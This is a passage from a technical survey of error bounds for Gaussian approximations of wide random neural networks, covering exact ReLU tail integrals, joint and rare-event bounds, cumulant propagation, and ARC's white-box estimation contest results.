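The exact ReLU formulas of Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan have n^L terms, which made them very slow for three hidden layers. For the probability of exceeding a threshold, the product structure avoids this growth. Write the output as F = √A × Z, with Z a standard Gaussian. Since the factors of A are independent, the average of |F|^s is

M(s) = (the average of |Z|^s) × (the average of B^(s/2))^L.

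The depth appears only as an exponent. The average of |Z|^s has a closed form in terms of gamma functions, and the average of B^(s/2) is a sum over the possible numbers of active neurons in one layer:

E[B^(s/2)] = (4/n)^(s/2) × Σ_k [binomial probability of k] × Γ((k + s)/2)/Γ(k/2), for k = 1 to n.

A standard inversion formula then gives the probability for any positive threshold t:

P(F > t) = (1/2π) ∫₀^∞ Re[M(c + iy) t^(−c−iy)/(c + iy)] dy,

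where c is any positive number. The integrand falls off exponentially as y grows. At width 1,024, about 70 values of y and a few hundred values of k are enough to bring the numerical error close to the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. This takes a few million operations at any depth, less than one run of a network with eight hidden layers. For a single probability in a particular ReLU network, the exact integral therefore remains the most accurate option, as it was for one hidden layer. The proven bound keeps the advantage that one formula covers all widths, and here it covers all depths too.

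Neither the product formula nor this integral applies to activation functions such as tanh, which flattens large inputs. A layer's effect then depends on the size of its input, and the average of A differs from the limiting variance by an amount of order 1/n. Celli gives an explicit bound for smooth bounded activation functions, but for tanh with Gaussian weights, C_b = 1 and C_W = ½, its first term alone exceeds 1 at any width below about 350,000. Sampling still takes little computation, because the variance in each layer depends only on the variance in the layer before. A user can draw n Gaussians per layer, apply tanh, and compute the next variance from the average of the squares. One draw of A then takes about nL random numbers instead of the n²L needed to generate the weights.

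## Many outputs at once and rare events

Most networks have several outputs, and users often care about several inputs together, for example whether a random network scores one image higher than another. Such questions depend on the joint distribution of all these outputs. A total variation bound on that distribution covers every question with one error margin, while the margin for sampling widens slightly with each question added.

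### A thousand questions from one set of samples

Suppose a user fixes 1,000 yes-or-no questions about a random network in advance and wants to estimate the probability of a yes for each, with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01. The same sample of random networks can be used for all the questions. A union bound, which splits the 5% chance of a miss equally among the questions, raises the Hoeffding sample size from 18,445 to about 53,000. If all 1,000 questions are about thresholds for the same output, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality covers them with the original 18,445 networks. For 1,000 different outputs, that inequality and a union bound over the outputs cover every threshold for every output with about 53,000 networks.

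The number of outputs in a question does not affect the Monte Carlo margin. Whether all ten outputs are positive is a single yes-or-no event, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin as it would for one output. Extra inputs add only computing time, because each sampled network has to process all of them.

The sampling shortcut also works for several inputs. Given the previous layer, each neuron receives one number per input, and these lists of numbers are Gaussian vectors that are independent across neurons and share a known covariance matrix (Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues, 2026, *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*). For ten inputs and a width of 1,024, a user can therefore draw about 10,000 random numbers per layer instead of a million weights.

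### What the published bounds pay for dimension

For several inputs and outputs, Favaro and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/√n on the convex distance, which compares probabilities over all convex sets. The bound's constant grows as the 65/24 power of the number of quantities (inputs times outputs). With only one input, the power falls to 53/24. They call the exponent 65/24 an artifact of their recursive proof technique, and note that classical results give the power 7/4 for one hidden layer, one input and a bounded activation function.

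Because the bound shrinks only as 1/√n in the width n, offsetting these powers takes a much wider network. Going from one output to ten multiplies the bound by about 160, which takes a network 26,000 times as wide to offset. Going from one input to ten multiplies it by about 510, which takes a network 260,000 times as wide.

The bound also depends on how similar the inputs are. In the version for smooth activation functions, the constant contains λ^(−3/2), where λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the outputs' covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the variance of the combination of outputs that varies least. Two similar inputs give nearly equal outputs, so the difference between the outputs has a small variance and λ is small. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer under He initialisation, two inputs of equal length at an angle of 10° give outputs with a correlation of 0.985. In units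 where each output has variance 1, λ is then 0.015 and λ^(−3/2) is about 565.

### Recovering the 1/n rate

Favaro and colleagues conjectured that the joint rate could be improved to 1/n, as for a single output, but thought that proving this by Stein's method was beyond current techniques. Dario Trevisan instead used optimal transport to prove the 1/n rate in Wasserstein distance for any finite set of inputs. His result requires Gaussian weights, an activation function with bounded slope and an invertible limiting covariance matrix at every layer. Celli and Peccati used a different method to prove the same rate in total variation.

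Their argument adapts Trevisan's idea of treating typical and unusual hidden layers separately. Let A now be the covariance matrix of the outputs given the hidden layers, and K its infinite-width limit. When A is within λ/2 of K, a Taylor expansion limits the relative entropy to order 1/n². Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the relative entropy, so this part contributes order 1/n. Markov's inequality limits the probability that A lies further away. The result has the same two terms as for a single output:

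total variation distance ≤ C₃ ‖E[A] − K‖ + C₄ (E‖A − K‖⁸)^(1/4).

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Both constants have explicit formulas in terms of K and the number of quantities.

With one hidden layer, the first term is again zero for any inputs. The calculation is simplest for a ReLU network with He initialisation and two opposite inputs, x and −x. Each hidden neuron is active for exactly one of them, so the off-diagonal entries of A are zero and K is the identity matrix. The formula gives C₄ ≈ 21.9, and the fourth root is about 22.8/n at large widths. The bound is therefore about 500/n, which is vacuous below width 500 and still about 0.03 at width 16,384.

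Other pairs do worse, because C₄ grows quickly as λ shrinks. A user can avoid most of this growth by first whitening the outputs, which means replacing them with uncorrelated combinations of variance 1. Whitening is an invertible linear change of variables, so it doesn't affect total variation distance, and it makes K the identity for every pair. The table gives the results for two inputs of equal length, along with a sharper bound derived below.

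| Angle between inputs | Celli and Peccati, as stated | After whitening | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° | 500/n | 500/n | 2.2/n |
| 90° | 1,250/n | 530/n | 2.3/n |
| 10° | 180 million/n | 580/n | 2.5/n |

The sensitivity to similar inputs thus comes almost entirely from the units in which the theorem measures the outputs.

### A sharper joint bound

The last column uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the Gaussian average of the squared relative difference between two densities. The total variation distance is at most half its square root. For a mixture of Gaussians the divergence has a closed form. If A and A′ are independent draws of the whitened covariance matrix and I is the identity matrix, it equals

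E[det(I − (A − I)(A′ − I))^(−1/2)] − 1.

Since A averages to I, the leading term in the expansion vanishes and the rest is of order 1/n², so half the square root is of order 1/n. The formula breaks down when A is far from I, so the bound includes the probability of those cases as a separate term. At widths of 1,024 and above, that probability is too small to affect the figures in the table.

For m outputs at a single input, all outputs have the same conditional variance A, now a single number again. To leading order,

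total variation distance ≤ √(m(m + 2)/32) × Var(A).

With one hidden layer, Var(A) is 5/n, so the bound for ten outputs is about 9.7/n, or 0.0095 at width 1,024. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of outputs m, instead of as m^(53/24). The true distance also grows in proportion to m, at about 0.6m/n when there are many outputs, so the bound can't be improved much further.

Matching 0.0095 on 1,000 questions takes about 59,000 samples. With the shortcut, each sample needs one binomial, one chi-squared and ten Gaussian random numbers, and a laptop can generate them all in a fraction of a second. For the pair of inputs at right angles, matching the bound of 2.3/n at width 1,024 takes about 1.1 million samples. The shortcut uses only about 2,000 random numbers per sample, so generating them takes about 0.02 seconds at the GPU speed assumed earlier. Matching the whitened bound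 of Celli and Peccati takes 20 samples.

### Whole functions

Some questions involve infinitely many inputs, such as whether the output exceeds a threshold anywhere in a region, and these require a bound for the network as a random function. Favaro and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/8) at width n in a Wasserstein distance between functions, including for ReLU networks with inputs on a sphere. At width 16,384, n^(−1/8) is 0.30 before any constant, and halving that requires a network 256 times as wide. The rate is 1/√n for a weaker distance, defined using only twice-differentiable functionals with bounded second derivatives.

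The n^(−1/8) rate was nonetheless a large improvement. An earlier bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer had the exponent 3/(4n₀ − 2) in place of 1/8, where n₀ is the number of input coordinates. With ten coordinates, that exponent is below 0.08. But the constants in the newer bound are not explicit. Favaro and colleagues explain that these constants depend on traces of integral operators, which cannot be expressed directly in terms of the network's parameters.

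*Gaussian random field approximation via Stein's method* (2023) covers whole functions and allows non-Gaussian weights. But Celli and Peccati point out that its general bound does not shrink when all hidden layers widen at the same rate. For it to shrink, each layer must be wider than the fourth power of the next layer's width, so a layer of 100 neurons needs more than 100 million neurons in the layer before it.

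Sampling handles such questions by evaluating each random network on a grid of inputs. Whether the output exceeds 3 at any of 1,000 grid points is still a single event, so the usual Hoeffding margin applies. The output can peak between grid points, so a guarantee for the whole region would also need a limit on how quickly the output changes.

### Non-Gaussian weights

Balasubramanian and Ross (2026), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the Wasserstein distance at any finite set of inputs for general independent weights. Their theorem requires no condition on the limiting covariance matrix, so it still applies when two inputs are identical or proportional.

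The rate worsens quickly with depth. If the weights have finite moments of every order, the exponent is just under 1/6 with one hidden layer, 1/36 with two and 1/216 with three. At width 16,384, the corresponding bounds are 0.20, 0.76 and 0.96 before multiplying by the constant. With two hidden layers, the network must be about 70 billion times as wide to halve the bound.

The proof first compares the distributions using very smooth test functions, for which Stein's method needs no information about the covariance matrix. Converting the result to Wasserstein distance reduces the exponent to a third, and another step halves it. The proof repeats both steps at every layer. Balasubramanian and Ross suspect that the best rate may be 1/√n, but caution that this might require further assumptions.

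Celli proves a bound of order 1/√n in convex distance for general weights at several inputs. The theorem requires an invertible covariance matrix and an extra condition on the derivative of the activation function. Its constants are explicit, but the corresponding single-input constants were already far too large at practical widths.

### Conditioning on data

Joint bounds also matter for Bayesian networks, where a user conditions the random network on training data. The posterior distribution weights each network by the likelihood of the data and divides by the average likelihood. Celli and Peccati prove that the posterior total variation distance is also of order 1/n, but with an additional factor of

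(M/ℓ) × (1 + M/ℓ′),

where M is the largest possible likelihood, ℓ its average under the Gaussian and ℓ′ its average under the network.

If both averages are a hundredth of the maximum, the factor is 10,100. The averages can be far smaller when there are many precise observations, because few random networks fit every observation. The factor is large because computing the posterior involves dividing by a small number, so a small absolute error in that number is a large relative error. The same difficulty arises whenever the probability of interest is small.

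### Additive and relative error

An additive error bound of 0.01 is almost useless when the estimated probability is one in a million. The bound guarantees only that the true probability is between zero and about 1%, so it could be ten thousand times the estimate.

For the ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, the Gaussian probability that the output exceeds five standard deviations is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. At this threshold, the single-threshold error bound, 4.14/(nt⁴), is much smaller than the uniform bounds, but it is still 6.5 × 10⁻⁶. It guarantees only that the true probability is below 6.8 × 10⁻⁶, over twenty times the Gaussian estimate.

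The true probability is 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, which is only about 10⁻⁷ above the Gaussian value but 38% higher in relative terms. For large thresholds, the relative error is roughly 5t⁴/(8n), where t is the threshold in standard deviations and n is the width, so it grows quickly with the threshold even as the absolute error shrinks. At width 1,024, this expression reaches 1 at about 6.4 standard deviations, and beyond that the Gaussian formula can badly underestimate the risk.

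Plain sampling estimates rare events poorly. If an event has probability one in a million, 10,000 samples contain no example of it 99% of the time. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval then runs from zero to 0.037%, about 370 times the true probability. For a small probability p, an estimate from N samples has a mean squared error of about p/N, while always guessing zero has a squared error of p², so guessing zero is more accurate once p falls below 1/N. Reaching a relative standard error of 30% takes about 11/p samples, or 11 million for a one-in-a-million event.

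For the random-weight average, conditional Monte Carlo avoids this problem because the tail probability given A is positive in every draw. In the five-standard-deviation example, 1,000 draws of A give a relative standard error of about 3%. Counting outcomes would take nearly three billion samples to reach the same precision. The exact integral gives the probability without sampling.

### What large deviation theory provides

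A useful Gaussian theorem for rare events would bound the ratio of the true tail probability to the Gaussian one. The existing theory for random networks mostly has a different aim. A large deviation principle describes probabilities that fall exponentially as the width n grows, in the form

probability ≈ exp(−n × the smallest value of I in the event),

where the rate function I measures how unlikely each outcome is.

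Macci and colleagues prove such a principle for deep networks with Gaussian weights and activation functions of bounded slope, including the ReLU. Their result covers the whole output function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. Earlier functional results excluded the ReLU, and a 2025 theorem by Vogel included it only for finitely many inputs. Macci and colleagues also identify a step in Vogel's proof that can fail and give a different argument for that step.

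The theorem divides the output by √n, so it concerns thresholds of the form c√n. With one hidden layer, the exponent per neuron is the smallest value of

c²/(2a) + J(a)

over all conditional variances a. Here J(a) is the exponent for the event that the hidden layer produces that variance, and c²/(2a) is the exponent for a Gaussian of variance a exceeding the threshold. When c is large, it is much less unlikely for the hidden layer to produce a large variance than for a Gaussian of ordinary variance to go that far. For the ReLU, the exponent then grows in proportion to c instead of c², so the far tail is much heavier than a Gaussian tail.

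The large deviation principle gives poor estimates of actual probabilities. At width 1,024, five standard deviations correspond to c = 0.156, and the exponential formula gives 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, about 13 times the true value. The principle omits every factor that changes more slowly than exponentially in n. Here those factors matter more than the network's departure from a Gaussian, so the ordinary Gaussian formula is much closer.

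Moderate deviation principles cover thresholds that grow with n but more slowly than √n, which is closer to the range that matters in practice. But they also determine only the leading exponent in a limit, and don't bound the relative error at a given width. *Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (2026) cites a paper on large and moderate deviations for Gaussian networks and a 2026 extension of large deviations to convolutional Bayesian networks.

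### A measured result for one fixed network

Conditional Monte Carlo over the weights does not help with one fixed network, which is the case that matters to ARC. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gave the example of a budget of a billion model runs and a catastrophe with probability below one in a billion. Such a small probability still matters because a change in the inputs can make the event much more likely.

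Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events. This method passes estimated cumulants of the activations through the layers instead of running inputs through the network. Their networks had random weights, width 256 and four hidden layers. The last hidden layer used a step function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3, so the average output was a small probability. They tracked cumulants up to order K = 3, which took about as much computation as running 5,695 samples, and grouped 205 random seeds by the size of the true probability.

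Cumulant propagation's relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need about 6.3 million runs to reach that accuracy, more than 1,000 times as much computation. Cumulant propagation outperformed every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

These are measured errors, averaged over random networks, and no theorem guarantees them. Wu and colleagues' theorems assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes the ReLU and the step function. They also bound an additive error. For K = 3 the mean squared error is of order 1/n³. If the unknown constant is 1, this corresponds to an error of about 0.00024 at width 256, which is over 100 times a probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶.

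Importance sampling is also a stronger competitor than plain sampling for rare events. It draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common, then reweights the results to correct for this. Hilton described tests on small language models with one to four layers, where the events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use about 100,000 model runs. Two importance sampling methods performed best. A method that split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined them across samples came next, ahead of plain sampling and a simple Gaussian fit. The Gaussian fit did badly because it matched the bulk of the distribution but missed the tails.

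## Estimating one fixed network's average output from its weights

To find the average output of one network with known weights over random inputs, a user can run random inputs through the network and average the outputs, or calculate the average from the weights without running the network. The Gaussian theorems and the sampling shortcuts don't give this average.

### The matching sampling principle

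Sampling is a demanding standard because it works for any function, however complicated. ARC's research on calculating properties of networks from their weights had no test of when a method was good enough until ARC adopted sampling as a benchmark.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such a calculation, given the right explanation of the network, can always match the accuracy of sampling in about the same computing time. Under the conjecture, each architecture has one estimator, and each set of weights has an explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights' length.

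The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the main idea is that the estimator may not assume untried inputs behave like tried ones. Suppose a function of n bits returns 1 on all hundred inputs tried, while a simple analysis predicts an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation of the pattern has to return 100/2ⁿ, because the results are evidence about only those hundred inputs and the predicted average of 0 still applies to the rest.

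ARC supports the conjecture by arguing that any discrepancy too large to be chance must have a structural cause, which an explanation could describe. For example, a simple analysis of a circuit with 100 input bits might predict an average output of 0.5 when the true average is 0.49. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because several gates reuse the same inputs, an explanation can list the resulting correlations, and the estimator can correct for them. If instead the output depends on only 10 of the bits and happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations, the explanation can name those bits, and the estimator can try every combination. With time for only 512 combinations, the estimator would do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC aims to match sampling in general and expects to beat it only in some cases.

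This version has a loophole, since the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the function a second input, the context. The same explanation has to work for every context, and the error limit applies on average over random contexts. For a randomly initialised network, ARC treats the weights themselves as the context. The explanation can then be empty, and the estimator only has to be accurate on average over networks. The cumulant propagation theorems have the same form.

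### How cumulant propagation works

Cumulant propagation starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn. It describes these distributions by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. For two activations X and Y, with κ denoting a cumulant,

E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y).

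The same rule defines higher-order cumulants. To get the average of a longer product, one splits its factors into groups in every possible way, multiplies the groups' cumulants for each split, and adds up the results. For Gaussian variables, all cumulants of order three and above are zero.

The user chooses K, the highest order to track. At K = 2, the method approximates the inputs to each layer's neurons as jointly Gaussian. This approximation is reasonable in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many small contributions from the previous layer. Orders 3 and 4 correct for departures from a Gaussian.

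Cumulants can be passed through a weight matrix exactly. The covariance of two weighted sums is a double sum over the covariances of their terms, and an order-r cumulant is likewise an r-fold sum over the order-r cumulants of the terms. In a layer of width n, the order-r cumulants form an array with nʳ entries, and multiplying it by the weights takes on the order of nʳ⁺¹ operations. At width 256, the third-order array has 17 million entries and the fourth-order array has 4.3 billion.

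The activation function is harder to handle, because the cumulants after a ReLU depend on the whole distribution of its input. Wu and colleagues expand the activation function in Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t. Under a standard Gaussian, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. The coefficient hₖ is the average of the function's k-th derivative under a Gaussian with the neuron's mean and variance. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, h₀ = 0.399, h₁ = 0.5 and h₂ = 0.399.

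If two neurons receive Gaussian inputs with covariance c, the covariance of their activations is

h₁h₁′c + ½h₂h₂′c² + ⅙h₃h₃′c³ + …,

where the primes mark the coefficients of the second neuron. In a wide random network, c is typically of order 1/√n for two different neurons, so the terms shrink quickly and the algorithm can stop early. A longer formula of the same kind, which sums over the ways in which cumulants can link several neurons, handles the higher orders.

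Stopping the expansion early gives the wrong variance for a single neuron's activation, because here c is the variance of the neuron's input, which doesn't shrink with width. For a ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, the first term alone gives 0.25 at any width, 27% below the true variance of 0.341. Wu and colleagues therefore also expand powers of the activation function, and they call the cumulants of these powers "power cumulants." The square of the ReLU, for example, has an average of exactly 0.5, and subtracting the squared mean of the ReLU gives the right variance.

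Odd values of K need one more correction, because cumulants in which every neuron appears an even number of times, such as κ(X, X, Y, Y), are larger than others of the same order. At K = 3, the fourth-order cumulants of this kind are too large to ignore, but tracking their sum, a single number, is enough to correct for them.

For K = 3 and above, Wu and colleagues also found a way to store the largest array with about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers instead of nᴷ, in a form that every step of the algorithm preserves. This factorised version gives the same answer as the basic algorithm with about 1/n as many operations, ignoring constant factors. But its operation count grows with the square of the depth, while the basic algorithm's grows linearly. At width 256 and K = 3, the leading terms of the published counts imply that the factorised version takes about a fifth as many operations as the basic one for four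 hidden layers, but more above about 27 layers.

### One layer in numbers

Suppose two hidden neurons receive z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6. The K = 2 algorithm gives these values after the ReLU:

- mean of each activation: 0.399
- variance of each activation: 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341
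- covariance of the two activations: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

The means and variances are exact, but the covariance is not, because the algorithm keeps only the first term of the expansion. Adding the second term would give 0.179, close to the true covariance of 0.180.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer receives the first activation minus the second. This difference has mean 0, and its estimated variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. If the difference were Gaussian, its average after another ReLU would be 0.399 × √0.382 = 0.246, but the true average is 0.178.

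Using the true covariance lowers the estimate to 0.227. The remaining error arises because the difference is far from Gaussian. It is exactly zero whenever both neurons are off, which happens 35% of the time. Including the fourth cumulant of the difference lowers the estimate further, to 0.206.

Two strongly correlated neurons are a hard test for a method designed for wide layers. At width 256, the inputs to two neurons in the first hidden layer typically have a correlation of about 1/16. The first term then gives the covariance to within about 2%, and each neuron in the next layer sums 256 contributions instead of two. With a single hidden layer, the method is exact, because the inputs to the ReLUs are exactly Gaussian and the average output depends only on the means of the activations.

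### The theorems

Wu and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with weights of variance 2/n, no biases and standard Gaussian inputs. Both hold as the width n grows while the number of hidden layers stays fixed, and both require polynomial activation functions. The error tolerance ε may shrink with width, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Theorem 5.1 guarantees an estimator that has mean squared error O(ε²), averaged over the random weights, and takes O(n²/ε²) operations. The O notation means "at most a constant multiple of", and the theorem doesn't specify the constants. Sampling has the same error and takes the same number of operations, up to constant factors. When ε² is at most of order 1/n², Theorem 5.2 guarantees that the factorised algorithm takes only O(n/ε²) operations, fewer than sampling by a factor of order n.

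Both theorems follow from the result that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. The proof first shows that the mean square of a true order-r cumulant of different neurons is at most of order n¹⁻ʳ, so the cumulants shrink as r grows. It then shows, layer by layer, that the cumulants the algorithm drops are too small to raise the error above order 1/nᴷ.

To reach an error of exactly 1/nᴷ, sampling needs about nᴷ runs of n² operations each, or nᴷ⁺² in total. The basic algorithm takes nᴷ⁺¹ operations and the factorised one nᴷ, which are n and n² times fewer. The theorems guarantee smaller savings in general because K must be a whole number. A tolerance slightly below 1/nᴷ requires the next order, which takes n times as many operations.

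The theorems treat depth as a constant, so they don't limit how quickly the error grows with depth. Based on a heuristic analysis, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of the output, is at most c(L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and c depends only on K. In their tests at width 256, the error grew roughly as Lᴷ in deeper networks. The error of sampling, divided by the same variance, doesn't grow with depth in this way.

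### Measured performance

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random seeds. They ran 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs through each network to find its true average output.

The conjecture gives a rough prediction for these tests. To match an error of (L/n)ᴷ, sampling needs (n/L)ᴷ runs, each of which takes about n²L operations. The factorised algorithm takes about nᴷL² operations in total. Sampling therefore takes n²/Lᴷ⁺¹ times as many operations as the factorised algorithm, up to unknown constants. The next table compares this ratio at width 256 with the measured gains of the factorised versions.

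| Hidden layers | Predicted gain, K = 3 | Predicted gain, K = 4 | Measured gain over sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,100 | 2,000 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 260 | 64 | about 10 to 100 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | a loss once K reaches 4 |

The prediction sets every constant to 1, so only its trend is meaningful. At a fixed width, the advantage shrinks quickly as depth increases, and faster at higher orders.

At large widths, the measured error fell in proportion to 1/nᴷ, as the theory predicts for polynomial activations. In narrow networks, raising K could make the estimate worse. In some settings, the mean squared error was more than ten times that of a single random run. Tests with tanh and with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, gave results similar to those with ReLU.

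In an ablation that removed the two corrections (power cumulants and the extra sum for odd K), the error stopped falling with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which choose inputs that cover the space more evenly than random draws do, are a stronger baseline than plain sampling. Wu and colleagues found that one based on scrambled Sobol sequences improved on plain sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. Cumulant propagation still did much better in shallow networks, but with four hidden layers, a tenfold gain over plain sampling could largely disappear against this baseline.

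The gains are also measured in counted operations rather than running time. On B200 GPUs, cumulant propagation still beat sampling for two hidden layers, but it generally did worse on running time than on operation count. A small share of the operations, written in slow Python code, took up most of the running time. The code also performed redundant operations on symmetric arrays, which the published counts exclude. An optimised implementation could come much closer to the counted gains, but the tests don't show how close.

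### A public contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows". In May 2026, ARC and the platform AIcrowd opened the contest to find better ones. Contestants write a program that estimates the average activation of every final-layer neuron in a set of random ReLU networks. They may use any method, including sampling. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. This share has a minimum value so that inaccurate methods can't win by using very little computation.

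The contest initially used networks of width 256 with 8 hidden layers. AIcrowd's *ground truth*, a page of the contest's documentation, gives a mean squared error of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for K = 2 and an activation variance of about 0.18. Sampling would need about 4,900 runs to match that error. The K = 2 algorithm takes about 7n³ operations per layer, while one sampling run takes 2n², so the algorithm takes about as much computation as 900 runs. At this size, the Gaussian approximation is about five times as efficient as plain sampling.

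Phase 1 kept the width at 256 but raised the depth to 32 hidden layers. This makes the ratio n²/L⁴ for K = 3 only 0.06, so the conjecture predicts that sampling will win, and several contestants found that it did. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* describes a sampling method that adjusts the drawn inputs to have the right moments. At equal compute, it beat the contest's plain Monte Carlo reference by a factor of 2.2. It also beat the analytic method that had taken most of the contestant's effort. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* reports a score of 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ for the analytic entry and 3.07 × 10⁻⁷, almost six times better, for a sampling entry from the same contestant.

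Depth also makes it harder to improve on plain sampling. The obvious control variate is a linear function of the network's input. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* reports that the best such function has a correlation with a neuron's activation of 0.86 after one layer, 0.41 after eight and 0.25 after 32. A control variate removes a share of the variance equal to the squared correlation, so this one would remove 74% after one layer but only 6% after 32.

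Phase 2 moved to networks of width 1,024 with 16 hidden layers and a budget of about 2.2 trillion operations per network (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026). The ratio n²/L⁴ is 16, which again favours cumulant propagation. *Everything we tried*, by the contestant 504aldo, describes a factorised K = 3 estimator that ranked about tenth, with a mean squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸. It used a quarter of the budget, which would be enough to run the network about 16,500 times. The variance of a final activation in a wide ReLU network of this depth is about 0.07, so plain sampling with that many runs would have a mean squared error of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, roughly 200 times that of the estimator.

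The two approaches can also work together. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) reports a Phase 2 entry that weights a form of covariance propagation at 75% and sampling with paired inputs at 25%. The mixture scored about 25% better than its baseline. Averaging helps because the sampling error is random and unrelated to the analytic method's error.

The published write-ups may not include the best methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The census attributes the lack of documentation to the prizes for the best score, which gave contestants a reason to keep their methods secret.

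### An average over networks is not a bound for one network

Cumulant propagation can beat sampling at practical widths, but nobody has proved an error bound for it that a user could compute. The theorems contain unspecified constants that depend on the depth, the activation function and K. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the theory "provides no guarantee about the performance at any particular width". Favaro and colleagues' 1/n theorem for deep networks also gives no guarantee at any particular width. Wu and colleagues also exclude the ReLU from their proofs, though they expect to be able to extend them to nearly all activation functions in use.

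Even with known constants, the theorems would bound only the average squared error over random networks. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average M exceeds M/δ with probability at most δ. So if the average squared error is at most M, at least 95% of the networks have a squared error of at most 20M.

If the conjecture holds with c = 1, a network with width 1,024, four hidden layers and K = 3 has M = (4/1,024)³, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the output's variance. For at least 95% of such networks, the estimate would be within 0.0011 standard deviations of the true average. Chebyshev's inequality gives a 95% sampling interval of the same width after 1/M samples, so the break-even sample size would be 17 million. Running the network that many times takes about 180 trillion operations, roughly 260 times as many as the factorised algorithm.

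The break-even sample size is inversely proportional to the constant c, so c = 260 would eliminate this saving. The constants in published Gaussian theorems have been much larger than 260, and the resulting bounds often exceeded the true error by a similar factor.

The two 95% guarantees also differ in meaning. With sampling, the 5% risk comes from the draw of the inputs and applies to any network each time someone samples, so a user who doubts the result can draw new inputs and try again. The basic and factorised algorithms always give the same answer for the same weights, so repeating the calculation doesn't help if a network belongs to the exceptional 5%, and the estimate doesn't show whether it does. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center makes the same qualification, writing that tracking more cumulants improves the accuracy "for most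 values" of the weights.

The share of exceptional networks could be very small. For polynomial activations, the technical supplement to Wu and colleagues' paper bounds the average of every power of the error, not just its square. By Markov's inequality applied to high powers, errors much larger than the typical size of n^(−K/2) become rare faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the width grows. Using only the mean square, a margin that covers all but one in a million networks is 1,000 times the root-mean-square error. Using the eighth power, it is 5.6 times the eighth root of the average eighth power. But these bounds also have unspecified constants, which may grow quickly with the power.

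All the evidence about actual errors comes from sampling. Wu and colleagues needed 17 billion runs per network to measure the errors of their estimates. AIcrowd uses a billion runs per network, which for 8 layers of 256 neurons takes about 30,000 times the computing budget set in its example configuration. Checking each estimate this way uses more computation than the method saves, because measuring a small error by sampling takes more runs than matching the estimate's accuracy by sampling.

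A user with many random networks can avoid sampling every one by testing only some of them. If the user draws 59 networks from the same distribution, applies cumulant propagation to each, and finds by sampling that all 59 errors are below some level, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of networks from that distribution have errors below it. If the true share were smaller, all 59 errors would fall below the level less than 5% of the time. Each measured error also needs its own sampling margin, which slightly raises the level or lowers the confidence. This test requires no constants and works for any activation function, but it takes more networks than Wu and colleagues used. With five networks, all with errors below the level, the user could be 95% confident only that at least about 55% of networks have errors below it.

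## Error guarantees for a particular set of weights, trained ones included

No single Gaussian error bound can be useful for every set of weights. If only one output weight is nonzero, the output is a multiple of a single ReLU activation, which can be exactly zero for half of all random inputs, however wide the network is. A guarantee for a particular network must therefore either exclude such weights or depend on a quantity computed from the weights that is large for networks like this one.

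### Guarantees for most output weights

Theorems that exclude some weights go back to Sudakov, who showed that, under mild conditions, most weighted sums of many random variables are close to Gaussian, even if the variables depend on each other. *Conditional Central Limit Theorems for Gaussian Projections* (Reeves, 2016) proves a version with an explicit constant. In a network, the variables are the activations X of the last hidden layer, which vary with the random input while the earlier weights stay fixed. The user draws the n output weights once, as independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, then keeps them fixed too.

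The bound uses the quadratic Wasserstein distance W₂, which measures the root-mean-square distance that probability mass must move instead of the average distance. For one output, the average of W₂² over draws of the output weights satisfies

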